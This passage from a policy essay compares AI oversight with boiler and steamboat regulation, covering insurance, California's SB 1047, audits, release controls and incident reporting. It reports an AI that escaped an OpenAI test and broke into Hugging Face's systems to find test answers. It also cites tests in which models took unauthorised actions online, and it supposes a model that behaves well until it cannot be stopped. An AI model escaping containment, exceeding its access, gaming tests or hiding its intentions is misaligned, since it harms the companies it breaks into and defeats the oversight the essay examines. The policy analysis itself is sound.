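Trout gives two other replies. The first is that insurers can require particular precautions even when they can't calculate what each one is worth, much as cyber insurers came to require a second proof of identity at login. The second is that even a crude premium, based on how widely a company's models are used, would make the company pay now for possible disasters later, and so discourage it from releasing models too fast. But this is a large concession, because if two developers of the same size pay the same premium, the more careful one gets no reward.

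### Many losses from one fault

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will hardly ever get more than 130, so a fund of $130 million is nearly always enough to cover a year's claims.

Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, with a 1% chance each year of a fault that affects every one of them. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but most years have no claims, and when the fault occurs, claims total $10 billion.

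Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom CSIS quotes, says insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Boiler insurers rarely had to worry about such correlated losses.

Supporters of AI insurance reply that nuclear power had a similar problem. Private insurers would not cover reactors on their own, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each operator now carries private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators must contribute, and the federal government backs both layers. A 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from AI companies outlines a similar system for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

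The nuclear system also includes serious inspection. American Nuclear Insurers, the only provider of some of the required cover, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and charges more for those that do badly. But the shared layer by itself did not seem to make the operators cooperate on safety. Trout notes that Congress added it in 1975, and that operators formed a mutual and an effective body to police themselves only after Three Mile Island. The possibility of a bill after some future accident was apparently too remote to change their behaviour.

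CSIS points out that the nuclear system covers roughly a hundred reactors in known places, where everyone can tell when an accident has happened. A faulty AI model could cause losses in thousands of businesses over several months, and lawyers could argue for years over whether these were one event. After a cyber attack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed for more than six years whether a $1.4 billion loss counted as an act of war.

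There is also a limit to what a fund can pay. An insurer that can lose at most $30 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $3 trillion disaster than a $30 billion one. Trout thinks this matters little if the limit is high, because the precautions against both would be much the same. That seems right for a failure that could cause either amount of damage, such as a faulty software update. It is less convincing for an engineered pandemic, where the most important precautions may be of no use against smaller accidents.

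### California's bill and the steamboat laws

A law can apply to every developer, including those that would rather go uninsured. In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey argues that California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have repeated the main mistake of the 1838 steamboat law, which was to leave the details of inspection unspecified. The bill would have left important technical details to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models.

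This part of the parallel is weak. The trouble in 1838 was that local inspectors each applied their own standard. A single board that writes rules for everyone is closer to the law of 1871, which Lindsey praises. The 1871 law also left many details to a national board. Congress had been more specific in 1852, when it required fusible alloys, which led to years of trouble with the Evans guard.

Lindsey also credits the 1871 law with supplying the central authority that earlier laws lacked, but the best evidence supports the 1852 law, since the measured fall in explosions came while local inspectors still did most of the inspecting.

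The criticism of the bill's thresholds is much stronger. The bill covered only models that exceeded both the computing limit and the cost limit. Starting in 2027, the state could have changed the computing limit, but not the cost limit. An earlier draft also covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the computing limit, but legislators removed that clause.

The Chinese model DeepSeek R1, released a few months after the veto, shows why the clause mattered. Lindsey cites estimates that training it took about 3% of the bill's computing limit and 6% of its cost limit. On one test of general ability, it beat frontier models that were months older. The bill would have been like a steamboat law that covered only expensive boilers, regardless of pressure.

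Lindsey wants rules that are specific but can adapt, and gives a British example of what happens when they cannot. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited these vehicles to two miles an hour in towns. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, some weighing fourteen tons, but thirty years later the same rules applied to cars of about one ton. Steamboat rules could be specific for decades because iron and steam technology changed slowly. Specific rules for AI would need frequent revision, and an expert board like the one in the California bill is an obvious body to do it.

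### Audits and permission to release

Illinois and New York now require developers of frontier models to hire outside auditors. According to CSIS, neither state licenses the auditors, sets rules for their independence or attaches any legal consequence to what they find. From July 2027, Connecticut may license up to five organisations to verify AI systems. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass will have some evidence in their favour if someone sues them.

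A draft bill in Congress would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, the sellers of risky investments paid credit rating agencies and chose whichever gave the best rating. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence, and that two of the state plans would bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check.

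The history of steamboat inspection suggests that barring AI verifiers from having a financial interest in developers would not be enough. The 1838 law barred inspectors with a financial interest in making steamboats, but inspectors still depended on owners' fees until the 1852 law gave them salaries. A regulator could do something similar for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning the verifiers itself.

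The federal government has begun to control some releases directly. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement to give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

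Unlike boiler insurers, these officials can stop a developer they turn down from going ahead. Steamboat owners, however, could read in the statute what pressure a boiler had to withstand, whereas The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, as McGregor and Hostetler advise, but they could publish the standard that a model must meet. Unless they do, developers can't design for it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every company alike.

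Tampering should in some ways be easier to detect with AI than with boilers. An explosion often destroyed the evidence that someone had tied down a valve, while a computer can record everything an AI agent does and store the record elsewhere. The difficulty is getting access to the record. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face announced that an intruder had spent about four days in its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI, which had escaped from a test and was looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions, but OpenAI had not agreed to provide one when CSIS wrote about the case.

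The steamboat law of 1871 put the steam register under an inspector's seal. A similar rule for AI would make developers store their agents' logs where an investigator could read them and the developer could not alter them. The rule would not help with models that anyone can download, because people can strip the safeguards from such a model on their own computers without an inspector knowing.

### Which accidents can teach

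Boilers killed thousands of people over more than a century, usually a few at a time, which made it possible to see what worked. The United States had roughly 180 explosions a year around 1890, so a fall of a third would have stood out from ordinary variation within a year or so. Rare disasters don't allow this kind of learning, because ten years without one would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance as high as about 26%.

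Many AI failures are frequent and local enough to learn from. McGregor and Hostetler describe an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down applications containing the word "women's", and a navigation app that sent drivers toward wildfires because the roads there were empty. Engineers can turn each case into a test that later versions must pass. CSIS cites a count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from the year before. Some of that rise must come from wider use and better reporting, so the count does not show whether AI is becoming safer per use.

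Developers can also act on such lessons much faster than boilermakers, whose old boilers stayed in use for years. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every customer in a day, although a bad correction would reach them all just as quickly.

Slow and scattered harms are harder to learn from, even when they are common. Trout gives the example of asbestos, which workers breathed in the 1950s and 1960s. The large lawsuits came decades later, when some of the companies responsible no longer existed. If AI gradually weakened people's skills or the quality of news, there might be no single accident to investigate and nobody to sue.

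For rarer dangers, near misses may have to provide the evidence that accidents otherwise would. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. CSIS says none of that summer's escapes did substantial harm, and it proposes a reporting system like the one American aviation has used since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of confidential reports a year under that system, in return for some protection from punishment. Illinois already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Three Mile Island shows why such reports should be shared, because the operators there had never heard about the similar incident at Davis-Besse.

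The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more hopeful that institutions will have time to learn. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity, which factories took decades to use well. They argue that new abilities affect the world only as fast as organisations adopt them, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They would rather make society better at absorbing failures than try to stop dangerous AI from spreading. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but still think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

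This argument is convincing for harms that grow with use. A hospital that introduces an AI system one ward at a time can notice its mistakes before they spread. It is less convincing for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during one of OpenAI's own tests and did not depend on anyone adopting the model. Still, Hugging Face found the intruder and recovered, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor want more of.

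The disagreement depends partly on whether serious AI failures will resemble the smaller ones that come first. Serious boiler explosions did resemble minor ones, so engineers could learn about the worst from the less harmful. The crack that killed 58 people at Brockton could have killed nobody if the boiler had stood in an empty field. Some AI failures may be similar. An agent that breaks into a company to find test answers could have done far more damage at a hospital, and the same barriers might prevent both break-ins. But a model that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped would leave no smaller accidents to study.
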